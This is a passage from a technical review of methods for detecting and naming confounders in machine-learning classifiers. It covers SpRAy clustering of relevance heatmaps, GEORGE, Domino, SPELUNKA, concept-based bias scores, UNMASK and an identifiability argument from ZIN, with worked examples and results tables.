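For example, suppose a model gives a photograph a score of 3 for "smiling", made up of 4 from one neuron and −1 from another. The first neuron gets three quarters of its input from the watermark and a quarter from the mouth, so the watermark receives a relevance of 3 and the mouth 1. The second gets all its input from the mouth, so the mouth also receives −1. The relevances total 3 for the watermark, which is the whole score, and 0 for the mouth. Some of Delzer and Bender's heatmaps for CelebA Smiling look much like this, with strong positive relevance on a bold watermark and none on the mouth.

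The basic rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. Contributions of 4 and −3.9 add up to 0.1, so a relevance of 1 turns into 40 and −39. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists the usual remedies, one of which adds a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the denominator. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ the two values shrink to 20 and −19.5, but they now add up to 0.5 instead of 1. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) notes that this variant does not guarantee a constant total. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, some rules can also assign relevance to a feature with no influence on the output, so a heatmap is only indirect evidence of what a model uses.

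Delzer and Bender used an extension called concept relevance propagation, which can restrict the backward pass to selected channels of the network. They computed scores for internal layers as well as for pixels. A colour cast covers the same pixels as the tissue it tints, so a heatmap of the image cannot distinguish them, but a deeper layer may represent them in different channels.

### From attribution maps to clusters

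Reading heatmaps one at a time is slow, and a handful of sensible ones proves little, since the confounder may be missing from those images. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced SpRAy to examine a whole dataset at once. Take the attribution maps $h_1,\dots,h_n$ of all images in one class, usually scaled down first. The procedure is then:

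1. Build a similarity graph. Connect each map to its $k$ nearest neighbours, with weight $s_{ij}=\exp\!\big(-\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2\big)$, and set all other weights to zero.
2. Compute the graph Laplacian $L=I-D^{-1}S$, where $S$ contains the weights and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with $D_{ii}=\sum_j s_{ij}$.
3. Find the eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues and write them side by side as columns. Row $i$ of this matrix, the spectral embedding, is a short description of map $i$.
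4. Cluster the rows with a standard algorithm such as k-means, or plot them in two dimensions.
5. Look at the images and heatmaps in each cluster, and judge which cluster reflects the confounder.

The eigenvectors are useful because multiplying a vector $u$ by $D^{-1}S$ replaces each map's value with the weighted average of its neighbours' values, so $Lu$ is zero when every map has the same value as its neighbours. If the graph consists of two unconnected clusters, this holds for a vector that is 1 on the first cluster and 0 on the second, and for the vector with those values swapped. Each separate cluster adds one eigenvalue of zero. When weak connections join the clusters, these eigenvalues are close to zero, and the number of them before the jump to the next eigenvalue (the eigengap) indicates how many clusters there are.

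For example, suppose four maps form two pairs, with a similarity of 0.9 within each pair and 0.05 between maps from different pairs, and each map's similarity to itself is set to 0. Every row of $S$ then adds up to 1, so $L=I-S$, and its eigenvalues are 0, 0.2, 1.9 and 1.9. The large gap after the second eigenvalue indicates two clusters. The first eigenvector has the same value for every map, so it doesn't distinguish them, but the second is $(1,1,-1,-1)$, which separates the pairs.

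This scheme works poorly for very small groups. In Delzer and Bender's symmetric datasets, each class has 500 training and validation images, 10 of them from the minority group. Each minority image has only nine others from its group, so with $k=15$ at least six of its connections are to majority images, however unusual its heatmap is. The similarity weights can weaken those connections, but a smaller $k$ is safer.

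### Judging what a cluster stands for

Delzer and Bender illustrate the method with handwritten digits. They coloured half of the zeros red and left all other digits white, so a model could recognise those zeros by their colour. The spectral embedding of the zeros formed two distinct clusters, one of red zeros classified by colour and one of white zeros classified by shape. This example is about as easy as the task gets, because the two groups are the same size and every zero is either red or white.

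Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, ran a harder version by training ten networks, each on data in which 20% of the images of one digit had a distinctive colour. The clusters separated well for six of the ten digits. The networks for 2 and 4 had barely learned the colour, so there was little to find. However, the network for 8 tended to mistake other digits for an 8 when they were coloured, and its clusters did not show this.

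Even a clear cluster needs interpreting. When Lapuschkin and colleagues analysed the classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag, they found four clusters. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and similar surroundings. The other two both came from the tag, one in portrait photographs and one in landscape, presumably because the tag's position in the map differs between the two formats. A program that treated each cluster as a separate confounder value would have split one confounder in two. The researchers checked their interpretation by pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, which changed the classifier's prediction from car to horse.

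The same study contains the best evidence that SpRAy can find a confounder nobody suspects. A second model, a neural network, recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make each photograph square, which is mostly plain blue in aeroplane photographs. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand, and noticed it only after SpRAy showed unusually distinct clusters for aeroplanes.

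The cluster that reveals a confounder is not always the most distinct one. Anders and colleagues scored classes of ImageNet photographs by how well their clusters separate, comparing the spread between clusters with the spread within them. High scores were a good sign of a likely confounder, but some classes with very low scores also had one. In the swimming trunks class, the two most separable clusters were valid pictures, and only the third contained the suspicious feature, bare male torsos. Summaries can make it easier to judge which clusters are suspicious. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025), for example, computes an average heatmap for each cluster of brain scans, though somebody still has to know which parts of the brain ought to matter.

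### Label quality on the five datasets

The table shows the groups Delzer and Bender obtained, with one column for each combination of class and confounder value. Each cell gives the group's true size, then its inferred size and, in brackets, the share of images in the inferred group whose confounder label is correct. A dash means no usable labels.

| Dataset version | First class, without confounder | First class, with confounder | Second class, without confounder | Second class, with confounder |
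|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 490 → 490 (100%) | 10 → 10 (100%) | 10 → 11 (81.8%) | 490 → 489 (99.8%) |
| Squares, asymmetric | 250 → 248 (99.2%) | 250 → 252 (98.4%) | 490 → 491 (99.8%) | 10 → 9 (100%) |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | 490 → 470 (99.1%) | 10 → 30 (20.0%) | 10 → 12 (58.3%) | 490 → 488 (99.4%) |
| CelebA Smiling, asymmetric | – | – | – | – |
| CelebA Blond, symmetric | – | – | – | – |
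| CelebA Blond, asymmetric | – | – | – | – |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | – | – | 10 → 11 (72.7%) | 490 → 489 (99.6%) |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 250 → 195 (71.3%) | 250 → 299 (64.5%) | 490 → 489 (99.8%) | 10 → 11 (81.8%) |
| Follicles | 401 → 434 (87.3%) | 125 → 92 (76.1%) | 114 → 145 (63.4%) | 660 → 629 (96.5%) |

(Delzer and Bender's text names the symmetric version of Smiling among those they left out, but their tables show that it was the asymmetric one.)

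The percentages are easy to misread, because they measure precision and not recall. In symmetric Smiling, 10 of the 500 people who are not smiling have an opaque watermark. SpRAy put 30 images into that group, and 20% of them, or 6, belonged there. The other 4 opaque images must be among the 470 in the "faint" group:

| People not smiling | Labelled faint | Labelled opaque | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
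| Faint watermark | 466 | 24 | 490 |
| Opaque watermark | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 470 | 30 | 500 |

Recall was therefore 60%. The 99.1% for the "faint" group is only slightly higher than chance, since about 98% of 470 images picked at random would be faint. Overall, 472 of the 500 labels (94.4%) are right, fewer than if every image had been labelled "faint".

SpRAy did better on the other groups of ten images. In Squares, it found at least nine of the ten in every minority group. In the symmetric version of Camelyon17, it labeled only one class and found eight of the ten images there. In the asymmetric version, it found nine. In symmetric Smiling, it found seven of the ten smiling people with a faint watermark.

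The Follicles row calls for some caution because its group sizes do not match Delzer and Bender's own description of the dataset, which allows at most 459 large growing follicles, not 660. Listing the classes in the opposite order would explain most of the difference, but one group would still have 125 images when the whole dataset contains only 117 of that kind.

### Why the labels got worse

Delzer and Bender attribute the decline mainly to the complexity of the confounder. The order of the results is consistent with this, since background brightness gave the best labels and gender gave none. But the datasets also differ in many other ways, and no experiment varied the complexity alone.

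They suggest that ten images may be too few and too varied to share a recognisable pattern of attributions. This is plausible, more so for faces than for squares, but it can't be the whole explanation, because SpRAy also did poorly on much larger groups. Each asymmetric dataset has one class split evenly, with 250 images for each confounder value. On both asymmetric CelebA datasets, SpRAy gave no usable labels for that class either. On asymmetric Camelyon17, it labelled only about two thirds of the evenly split class correctly, where guessing would get half, though it found nine of the ten minority images in the other class. The smallest group in Follicles has over a hundred images, yet more than a third of the labels in one inferred group are wrong.

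A second suggestion is that continuous confounders are harder to separate into clusters. The copyright tag in the horse photographs was either present or absent, whereas the watermark in CelebA Smiling varies only in opacity. Two-dimensional plots of the embedding often showed images lined up by confounder value, with no gap to divide them at. Yet background brightness in Squares is also continuous, and it caused almost no errors. It may have mattered more that the watermark is small and tends to blend into the picture. It would help to know whether the 24 faint watermarks labelled "opaque" had opacities just below 0.5, but Delzer and Bender don't report this.

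The evidence that the choice of network layer matters is stronger, because Delzer and Bender could compare layers within one trained model. On symmetric Squares, clustering attributions from layer 6 separated bright from dark backgrounds. Clustering those from layer 12, the second to last, split the majority into fragments that followed brightness less closely. This comparison relies on plots rather than measured label accuracy, but Anders and colleagues saw something similar on ImageNet, where clusters for laptops separated best in the pixels and those for swimming trunks at the fourth layer. On Follicles, symmetric Smiling and asymmetric Camelyon17, Delzer and Bender usually got their best labels from one of the last two layers before the output. They found no way to choose the layer except by trying several and looking at the results.

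Sometimes the clusters formed around a different feature. A few Camelyon17 images from one hospital have a black bar across part of them, and in the symmetric version all of these happened to be in the same class. They stood out more than the ten images with the unusual colour cast, so SpRAy grouped them instead. In CelebA Blond, the clusters often followed the background colour. The plots show both patterns clearly, but Delzer and Bender did not test whether the models relied on either feature. One could do so by, for example, adding black bars to other images.

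If the models did rely on them, SpRAy was working as intended, because it groups images by what influences the model, which may not be the confounder the researchers chose. A confounder the model uses only a little will also leave few traces in the attribution maps, which may be part of the problem with gender. Slight use does not explain SpRAy's failure on asymmetric Smiling, where the uncorrected model got 99% of its worst group wrong.

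### Clusters drawn by hand

Delzer and Bender made the labels in the table by hand. They tried four clustering algorithms on the spectral embeddings, but only DBSCAN produced usable labels, and only occasionally. They therefore plotted each embedding and drew the clusters themselves in ViRelAy, an interactive viewer. *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (2021) presents this viewer and two companion programs, one for computing attributions and one for analysing them across a dataset.

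The difference in group size probably explains part of the failure. K-means with two clusters chooses two centres to minimise the sum of squared distances from each point to its nearest centre. If 490 majority points are spread evenly along a line of length 1, and the 10 minority points are together at one spot beyond its end, cutting the majority in half gives a smaller sum than separating the minority, unless the minority is more than about 2 from the middle of the line. DBSCAN looks for dense regions regardless of how many points they contain, so it is less prone to this error.

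Drawing clusters by hand is harder when one does not know what to expect. Delzer and Bender made their plots with t-SNE and UMAP. UMAP separated the groups more sharply but also tended to split the majority into several pieces, any of which could be mistaken for a separate group. They knew that each class contained two groups and which feature distinguished them, and they used that knowledge to judge the results as they tried many layers, numbers of eigenvectors and ways of preparing the heatmaps. Convincing heatmaps, the usual cue, did not help much, since clear heatmaps often led to poor clusters on CelebA and less clear heatmaps often led to good clusters on Squares. They doubt that someone who did not know the confounder could have obtained the same labels. The figures in the table are therefore close to the best that SpRAy could do on these data.

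### Clustering internal representations

A simpler approach is to cluster the network's activations instead of explanations of its decisions. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) do this in *No Subclass Left Behind* with a method called GEORGE. They train a network normally, record the activations that enter the last layer, reduce their dimension with UMAP and cluster them within each class. They then use the clusters as groups for Group DRO.

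They argue that the groups should be visible in the activations, because the last layer's output depends only on the activations it receives. If two groups of the same class had identical distributions of activations, the model would be equally accurate on both. A large gap in accuracy therefore implies that the groups' activations differ, but the difference may be too small for a clustering algorithm to pick out among all the others.

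Sohoni and colleagues also found that k-means and a related method often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones. To address this, they ask for more clusters than needed, keep the small ones that are clearly distinct and discard the rest. They use a standard measure of cluster quality to set the numbers of clusters. Delzer and Bender do not report trying this on their embeddings.

The whole procedure is automatic. On Waterbirds, every run produced a cluster that contained at least 91% of the waterbirds on land, though they made up only about 19% of the cluster. On CelebA, the best cluster for blond men contained 88% of them, and they made up 14% of the cluster, compared with 6% of all blond people. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds and from 40.3% to 53.7% on CelebA, where Group DRO with true labels reached 89.3%.

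Replacing the activations with those of a large network pretrained on other images raised precision on CelebA to 93%, lowered recall to 68%, and brought worst-group accuracy to 87.3%. The confounder here is gender, for which Delzer and Bender got no labels from SpRAy. Gender is therefore not too complex for clustering in general, given a good representation and, in this case, more than 160,000 training images. But the pretrained network did worse than the ordinary one on the other datasets, and Sohoni and colleagues had no automatic way to choose between the two networks.

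GEORGE also found a group that nobody had labelled in a set of skin-lesion images. Nearly half of the benign lesions have a coloured patch beside them, which makes them easy to classify. In 70% of runs, GEORGE also split up the benign lesions without a patch and isolated a group in which most lesions had needed a biopsy to diagnose. The model did worse on this group than on the others.

Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer (2024) argue in *ExMap* against clustering activations, because they also contain information irrelevant to the decision. They instead cluster LRP heatmaps, as SpRAy does, but fully automatically, using the eigengap to choose the number of clusters. Combined with DFR, this method achieved higher worst-group accuracy than GEORGE on every dataset they tested. On CelebA, again with gender as the confounder, it came within five points of Group DRO with true labels.

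Chakraborty and colleagues worked under far easier conditions than Delzer and Bender, which may explain why their findings seem to conflict. They started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, and they clustered CelebA's validation set, which contains roughly 180 blond men, while Delzer and Bender had ten. They also judge their groups mainly by the accuracy of the corrected model. DFR balances the classes regardless of how the groups are chosen, and LaBonte and colleagues got most of their improvement on CelebA from class balancing alone. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the clusters match gender.

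### Alternatives to SpRAy

SpRAy has several alternatives besides manual annotation. GEORGE, EIIL, SPARE, GIC and Just Train Twice all infer groups without annotated confounders, and SSA extends a small set of labels to the rest of the data. Delzer and Bender, however, write that to their knowledge no broadly suitable alternative exists apart from manual annotation, and they cite Just Train Twice only as a correction method.

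Their results allow a comparison between SpRAy and a plain list of the model's errors on symmetric Smiling, where the uncorrected model had not memorised all its training images. Their reported accuracies imply that this model misclassified 94 of the 1,000 training and validation images, including 17 of the 20 from the minority groups. The hand-drawn SpRAy clusters assigned 42 images to those groups, 13 of them correctly. SpRAy's groups were thus purer (31% correct against 18%), but the list of errors found more of the minority images (85% against 65%) and required no tuning or hand-drawn clusters.

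A narrower version of their statement is easier to defend. Most of the alternatives succeeded on thousands of images, often with pretrained networks and some labelled validation data for tuning. Nobody has shown that they work with 800 training images, random starting weights and eight images in the smallest group. But by that standard SpRAy is not broadly suitable either, since it gave complete labels for only five of the nine dataset versions and good labels for two.

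For datasets this small, manual annotation is also a stronger competitor than they suggest. Anyone able to tell which cluster contains the opaque watermarks can also label the images directly, and at five seconds each, 1,000 images take less than an hour and a half. On larger datasets, clustering and annotation can work together. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, use SpRAy or a similar method only to find a few examples of a confounder. From these they compute its CAV $v$ and give every other image, with activations $a(x)$, the score

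$$s(x)=v^{\top}a(x).$$

A person checks the highest-scoring images and corrects their labels, then the researchers recompute the CAV and repeat the process. Mistakes in the first clusters do less harm this way because someone looks at the images before they enter a group.

Other researchers want to find confounders without any human involvement. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) maps how concepts influence one another inside a vision transformer, a common type of image network. It uses the map to list confounders automatically, with freight cars and hummingbirds as examples. The paper counts a concept as a confounder if the model relies on it for a class even though the two rarely occur together in unbiased data. This definition requires some knowledge of what unbiased data look like, which a team with a single biased dataset does not have.

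## Describing suspected confounders in words

A cluster of heatmaps or a list of errors is of little use until somebody works out what the images have in common. Some methods instead output a short description, such as "men with blond hair", which a team can check on new images or use to decide which images to label. In this literature, a "slice" is a set of samples that share an attribute. A minority group, such as landbirds on water, is one example. Slice discovery means finding slices on which a model does badly, without labels for the attribute.

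### Domino

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, presented the first slice discovery method that also describes its slices in words. It relies on a model such as CLIP, which has one encoder for images and another for text. Training on captioned pictures makes the two encoders give similar vectors to a picture and its caption, so a photograph of a man ends up close to the words "a man". Domino has three steps:

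1. Turn every validation image into a vector $z_i$ with the image encoder.
2. Fit a mixture model that sorts the images into slices by their vectors $z_i$, their classes $y_i$ and the classifier's predictions $\hat y_i$.
3. Compare each slice with thousands of candidate phrases and output the phrase that fits best.

In step 2, each slice $S_j$ has a normal distribution for the vectors and its own probabilities for the classes and predictions. The fit maximises

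$$\sum_{i}\log\sum_{j}P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,\big[P(y_i\mid S_j)\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)\big]^{\gamma}.$$

The setting $\gamma$ determines how much the errors count compared with the images' appearance. Suppose a classifier wrongly labels a blond man "not blond". Judged by appearance, his picture is 100 times as likely under a slice of correctly classified blond women as under a slice of errors. But the wrong prediction has a probability of 0.05 in the first slice and 0.9 in the second, which is 18 times as high. If the slices are otherwise alike, the picture goes to the slice of blond women at $\gamma=1$, because 18 is less than 100. At $\gamma=2$ the factor of 18 is squared to 324, so the picture goes to the error slice.

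For step 3, Domino subtracts the average vector of the slice's most common class from the slice's own average, and picks the phrase $t$ with the highest score

$$z_t^{\top}\big(\bar z_{\text{slice}}-\bar z_{\text{class}}\big).$$

In a simple example, vectors have one coordinate for blond hair and one for being a man. Blond people average $(1,\,0.1)$ and the slice averages $(1,\,0.9)$. Without subtracting the class average, the phrase "blond hair" at $(1,0)$ would score 1, higher than "man" at $(0,1)$, which would score 0.9. With the subtraction, the scores are 0 and 0.8, so Domino outputs "man", which distinguishes the slice from the rest of its class.

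### How often Domino finds the slice

To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each case had a classifier that did badly on a slice they had labels for. Domino identified the slice in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, they also checked Domino's descriptions of the slices. When a confounder had caused the errors, the slice's name or a synonym was the top phrase in 41% of cases and among the top ten in 55%.

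For confounders, however, a much simpler method found the slices more accurately than Domino's mixture model. It sorts the images only by true class and predicted class, so landbirds misclassified as waterbirds form one slice. This is similar to the error list in Just Train Twice. Domino's mixture model was far better on slices that were rare or had wrong labels, where its precision was about twice that of GEORGE, the next-best method.

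With trained classifiers, CLIP's vectors beat the classifier's own activations by nearly 15 points overall, but by much less when a confounder caused the errors, presumably because a classifier that relies on a confounder also represents it. CLIP's vectors did no better than those from a large network trained only on images. CLIP's main advantage for confounders therefore seems to be that it allows them to be described in words.

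These comparisons scored each slice by the share of its top ten images that truly belong to it. Delzer and Bender's symmetric validation sets have two images per minority group, so even a slice with both images ranked at the top would score only 20%.

### Whether the slices lead people to correct conclusions

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested slices on 15 computer science students with some experience of machine learning. The model was a ResNet-18 that detected objects in everyday photographs, and the test used airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each kind of object, they took four slices from Domino, four from a similar method called PlaneSpot and, as a baseline, four random samples of the model's errors.

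Each student saw the top 20 images from each of 12 slices, without knowing which method had produced the slices. For each slice, the student described a group of images on which they suspected the model does badly. Three students described each of the 60 slices, giving 180 hypotheses. The researchers then collected up to 40 images matching each description. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 points below its accuracy on that kind of object in general.

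| Source of the slices | Correct hypotheses (%) | Images that fit the student's description (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35 | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49 | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73 | 12.9 |

Domino clearly beat the baseline, but PlaneSpot's lead in correct hypotheses was not statistically significant. The students wrote their own descriptions, so the result supports Domino's slices but does not test its automatic phrases.

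Hypotheses were no more likely to be correct when the slice looked consistent. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted the description, 60% of hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% for the two tools overall. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the tools misrepresent a group by picking out the errors within it. For example, a slice of 20 missed giraffes, all behind fences, might seem to show that the model does worse on giraffes behind fences, even if it misses 30% of giraffes whether or not they are behind fences.

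The three students also often disagreed, giving equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the tools' slices and three different ones for 30%. The study left out 44 hypotheses because the researchers found fewer than 15 matching images for each. This matters for confounders because minority groups are rare, which makes hypotheses about them especially hard to check.

### Comparing captions

Instead of finding a slice and then describing it, one can describe every image first. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, do this to audit vision-language models, which process both images and text, when people use them for image search. Their method needs no class labels:

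1. A captioning model describes each image in a collection, for example of people.
2. A language model extracts short terms from the captions, such as "smiling" or "black shirt", and a clustering step merges synonyms.
3. The model under test ranks the images by how well they match a query, such as "person".
4. For each term $e$, the method computes how much more common it is among the $k$ top-ranked images than in the whole collection:

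$$\Delta(e)=p_{\text{top-}k}(e)-p_{\text{all}}(e).$$

Captions contain mistakes, but these need not reverse the result. If the captioner mentions $e$ in a share $\alpha$ of the images that show it and a share $\beta$ of those that don't, then on average

$$\Delta_{\text{observed}}(e)=(\alpha-\beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}(e).$$

With $\alpha=0.7$ and $\beta=0.1$, a true difference of 20 points appears as 12. The direction is right as long as $\alpha>\beta$. This derivation assumes that the captioner has the same error rates on top-ranked images as on the rest. If it mentions smiles more readily for women and the search ranks women higher, smiling would look over-represented even if it were equally common in both sets.

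When a model called AIMv2 was used to search a collection of faces for "person", Asian women were 18.7 percentage points more common among the top images than in the whole collection, Asian men 16.9 points and smiling people 12.3 points. Parent and colleagues compared 15 combinations of search term and model with results on a second set of faces, and the direction of the difference was the same for 14 of them.

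In their most convincing test, they planted a confounder by turning half of a set of television photographs grey, then searched for "expensive" with CLIP. None of the top 20 images was grey, which would happen by chance about once in a million searches. When they removed the direction for "black-and-white" from the query's vector, grey images became about as common among the top results as in the whole set, so CLIP had been using colour. Their test on Waterbirds is much weaker, because although water and trees often appear in the captions, this shows only that the captioner detects backgrounds.

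The researchers also measured how well the terms predict which images rank in the top 5%. With 16 terms, the AUC averaged 0.93 over six searches, compared with about 0.79 for an adapted version of Domino. But a legitimate feature would also predict the ranking, and they leave people to judge which associations are harmful.

### Naming concepts inside a classifier

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, look for confounders in the classifier's own activations. They need a trained classifier and a separate set of images with class labels but no group labels. For each class, they cut the images that the classifier assigns to it into patches, and approximate the activations $a$ of every patch as a sum of ten concept vectors $w_k$:

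$$a\approx\sum_{k=1}^{10}u_k w_k,\qquad u_k\ge 0.$$

The patches with the largest $u_k$ show what concept $k$ looks like, and a separate open-vocabulary image classifier provides candidate names for the concept.

The classifier's mistakes then indicate which concepts are confounders. A waterbird mistaken for a landbird still has a waterbird's features, so its background probably lacks water, while a landbird mistaken for a waterbird probably has water behind it. Vitry and colleagues shift the activations of each misclassified image in the direction that reduces the loss, $a'=a-d\,\nabla_a L$, and check which concepts appear or disappear. A concept's bias score is the average of two net shares: how often it appears in images the classifier wrongly left out of the class, and how often it disappears from images it wrongly included. If "sea" appears in 70% of the missed waterbirds and disappears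 from 60% of the false ones, its score is 0.65. Vitry and colleagues treat scores above 0.55 as a sign of a confounder, a threshold they chose using datasets whose confounder they knew.

On Waterbirds, the suspicious concepts had names such as "wave", "sea" and "bamboo". Their average correlation with the background labels was 0.39, compared with 0.15 for other concepts. On CelebA, with gender as the confounder, the averages were only 0.16 and 0.12. The CelebA concepts showed parts of the face and hair, including eye make-up, lips and hairlines. Vitry and colleagues think that small patches cannot capture gender as a single concept because its signs are spread over the whole face.

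Removing the suspicious concepts from the activations, without retraining, raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8% on Waterbirds and from 43.4% to 53.8% on CelebA. Removing the same number of random concepts gave 43.7% and 45.4%, though the CelebA figure varied widely between runs. The classifiers therefore used at least some of the concepts the method found. On coloured digits, however, removing concepts that closely matched the colour lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 23.0%, probably because those concepts also encoded part of the digit's shape.

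The names can also be ambiguous. One suspicious concept for the blond class had names such as "human hair" and "golden thread", and its patches show long blond hair. The concept is a proxy for gender if it stands for hair length, but it is the causal feature if it stands for colour.

### Testing whether the named feature matters

A description may fit a pattern in the data that the classifier ignores. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, test for this in text classifiers. A language model reads unlabelled examples and writes each suspected confounder as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. The suspect then has to pass three tests:

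1. It must go along with one of the classes in two separate parts of the training data.
2. Among texts whose correct class is a different one, the classifier must predict the associated class more often when the feature is present than when it is absent.
3. When a language model rewrites texts to remove the feature but keep the meaning, the classifier's probability for the associated class must fall.

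On MultiNLI, ten features reached the later tests. BERT relied on nine of them, but RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same data, relied on only six. In sentiment classification, the classifiers relied on none of the features that the method had found in the data. Only a test of the particular model can therefore show whether it relies on a confounder found in the training data. Running the code on every text also gives group labels without any annotation.

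For images, *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) uses a multimodal language model to run the experiments. In up to ten rounds, the language model proposes an attribute that the tested model might rely on, generates or edits pictures to check, and revises its hypothesis if the tested model's scores don't fit. It reported that CLIP recognises teachers partly by their classrooms, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

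Such tests support a broad description better than a precise one. A picture of a teacher outside a classroom probably also lacks a blackboard and pupils, so a lower score doesn't show which of these the model uses. Text is easier to control because code can confirm that an edit removed the feature, but a language model still has to judge whether the meaning stayed the same.

### Confounders that nobody has named

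All these methods depend on a person or model having words for the confounder. Domino outputs the best phrase on its list even if none fits. In SPELUNKA, if the captioner never mentions a feature, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both zero and so is the observed difference, however much the model relies on the feature. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* depends less on words, because it can find a concept and show its patches even when the suggested names are poor.

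The colour cast in Camelyon17 would be a hard case because captions rarely describe a slight tint and general captioning models have seen few tissue slides. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained their own encoders for medical data on images or recordings paired with text, such as doctors' reports. But those reports are about the patient, so they may omit the scanner or the staining. *CB-SLICE* (2026) avoids the need for a separate model to write descriptions by using a concept bottleneck, a classifier that first predicts named concepts and then derives the class from them. Its explanations follow from how the classifier works, but they can only contain concepts that somebody included.

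Most of the tests also use confounders that already had names. Eyuboglu and colleagues built their test cases from existing labels, and Li and colleagues built 130 models by combining an object detector with a detector for an attribute they had chosen. Johnson and colleagues object that such tests measure only whether a method can find groups that are already annotated, and *GH-ESD* (2025) adds that the usual benchmarks contain mostly artificial confounders. Success rates for unknown confounders are probably lower than in these tests. Eyuboglu and colleagues themselves warn that a tool like Domino could give a false sense of security.

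### Larger vision-language models

Larger models might make all this unnecessary if they relied less on confounders. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 public models without training them on the benchmarks. Each model assigned an image to the class whose description best matched the image. The last column of the table gives the average effect, over 26 comparisons, of choosing a larger version of the same model with the same training data.

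| Measure | Correlation with model size | Correlation with size of training data | Effect of a larger version (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 0.68 | 0.59 | +2.6 |
| CelebA worst-group accuracy | 0.48 | 0.57 | −0.6 |
| UrbanCars worst-group accuracy | 0.05 | 0.41 | −4.2 |

On UrbanCars, which has two confounders, the larger version did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13, so the effect of size was more unpredictable than harmful. Training data mattered more than size. Models trained on one carefully filtered dataset averaged 78.7%, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size.

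The best of these models reached 89.2% on CelebA, about the same as Group DRO with true group labels, and 86.4% on UrbanCars, well above Group DRO. But another model with almost the same ImageNet accuracy reached only 31.2% on UrbanCars, and distinguishing the two required group labels. The largest model had 3.6 billion parameters, so the study doesn't cover the much larger systems that companies now offer.

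*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 larger models on 124 questions about everyday images, each with a different misleading feature. For example, an umbrella in sunshine can lead a model to answer that it is raining. The best model got 37.9% right, slightly below the 40.7% expected from random guessing, although the same models answered 64% to 85% of ordinary questions correctly. The questions were selected from GPT-4o's mistakes, which makes the scores look worse, especially GPT-4o's own 15.3%. On new images with the same misleading features, the best model reached 51.5%. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

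Fine-tuning one of the models on such images raised its accuracy from 35.2% to 78.4% on misleading features it had not seen in training. Its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%, so some of what it had unlearned was useful.

A model that relies on confounders may still be good at finding another model's confounders. A captioner that recognises waterbirds by the water can mention the water in its captions, which is all SPELUNKA requires. Parent and colleagues got similar results with three different captioners.

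Explaining why an error happened is harder than describing an image. To build their benchmark, Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of its 11,225 errors came from misleading features. It named 1,717, but human annotators accepted only 194. The prompt stated that the error was most likely due to a spurious correlation, which may have encouraged false alarms.

The researchers then generated ten images with each feature and ten without it, and kept the 124 cases in which the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. Even this test is lenient, because a model guessing with 50% accuracy would show such a drop about 13% of the time, and only one of the three models had to show it.

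## Why inputs and labels alone cannot identify the confounder

The automatic methods for inferring groups all assume something about what confounders are like. Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure, for example, assume that the first model relies mainly on the confounder. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proved that no method with only inputs and class labels can avoid such an assumption, because two datasets can match in every statistical respect and still have different confounders.

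### One dataset, two explanations

In their example, a label and two features each take the value 0 or 1. One can think of the features as the shape and colour of handwritten digits. The training data come from two environments of equal size, but nobody recorded which image came from which. Two explanations fit these data:

- Shape is the causal feature. The label matches the shape in 75% of images in both environments. The colour depends on the label and matches it in 80% of images in one environment and 90% in the other.
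- Colour is the causal feature. The label matches the colour in 85% of images in both environments. The shape depends on the label and matches it in 80% of images in one environment and 70% in the other.

Either way, the pooled data have a 75% match for shape and an 85% match for colour. For the datasets to be the same, the combinations must agree too. Shape and colour are independent once the label is fixed, so their probabilities multiply within each environment:

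| What matches the label | If shape is causal | If colour is causal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | ½(0.75·0.8 + 0.75·0.9) | ½(0.8·0.85 + 0.7·0.85) | 0.6375 |
| Only shape | ½(0.75·0.2 + 0.75·0.1) | ½(0.8·0.15 + 0.7·0.15) | 0.1125 |
| Only colour | ½(0.25·0.8 + 0.25·0.9) | ½(0.2·0.85 + 0.3·0.85) | 0.2125 |
| Neither | ½(0.25·0.2 + 0.25·0.1) | ½(0.2·0.15 + 0.3·0.15) | 0.0375 |

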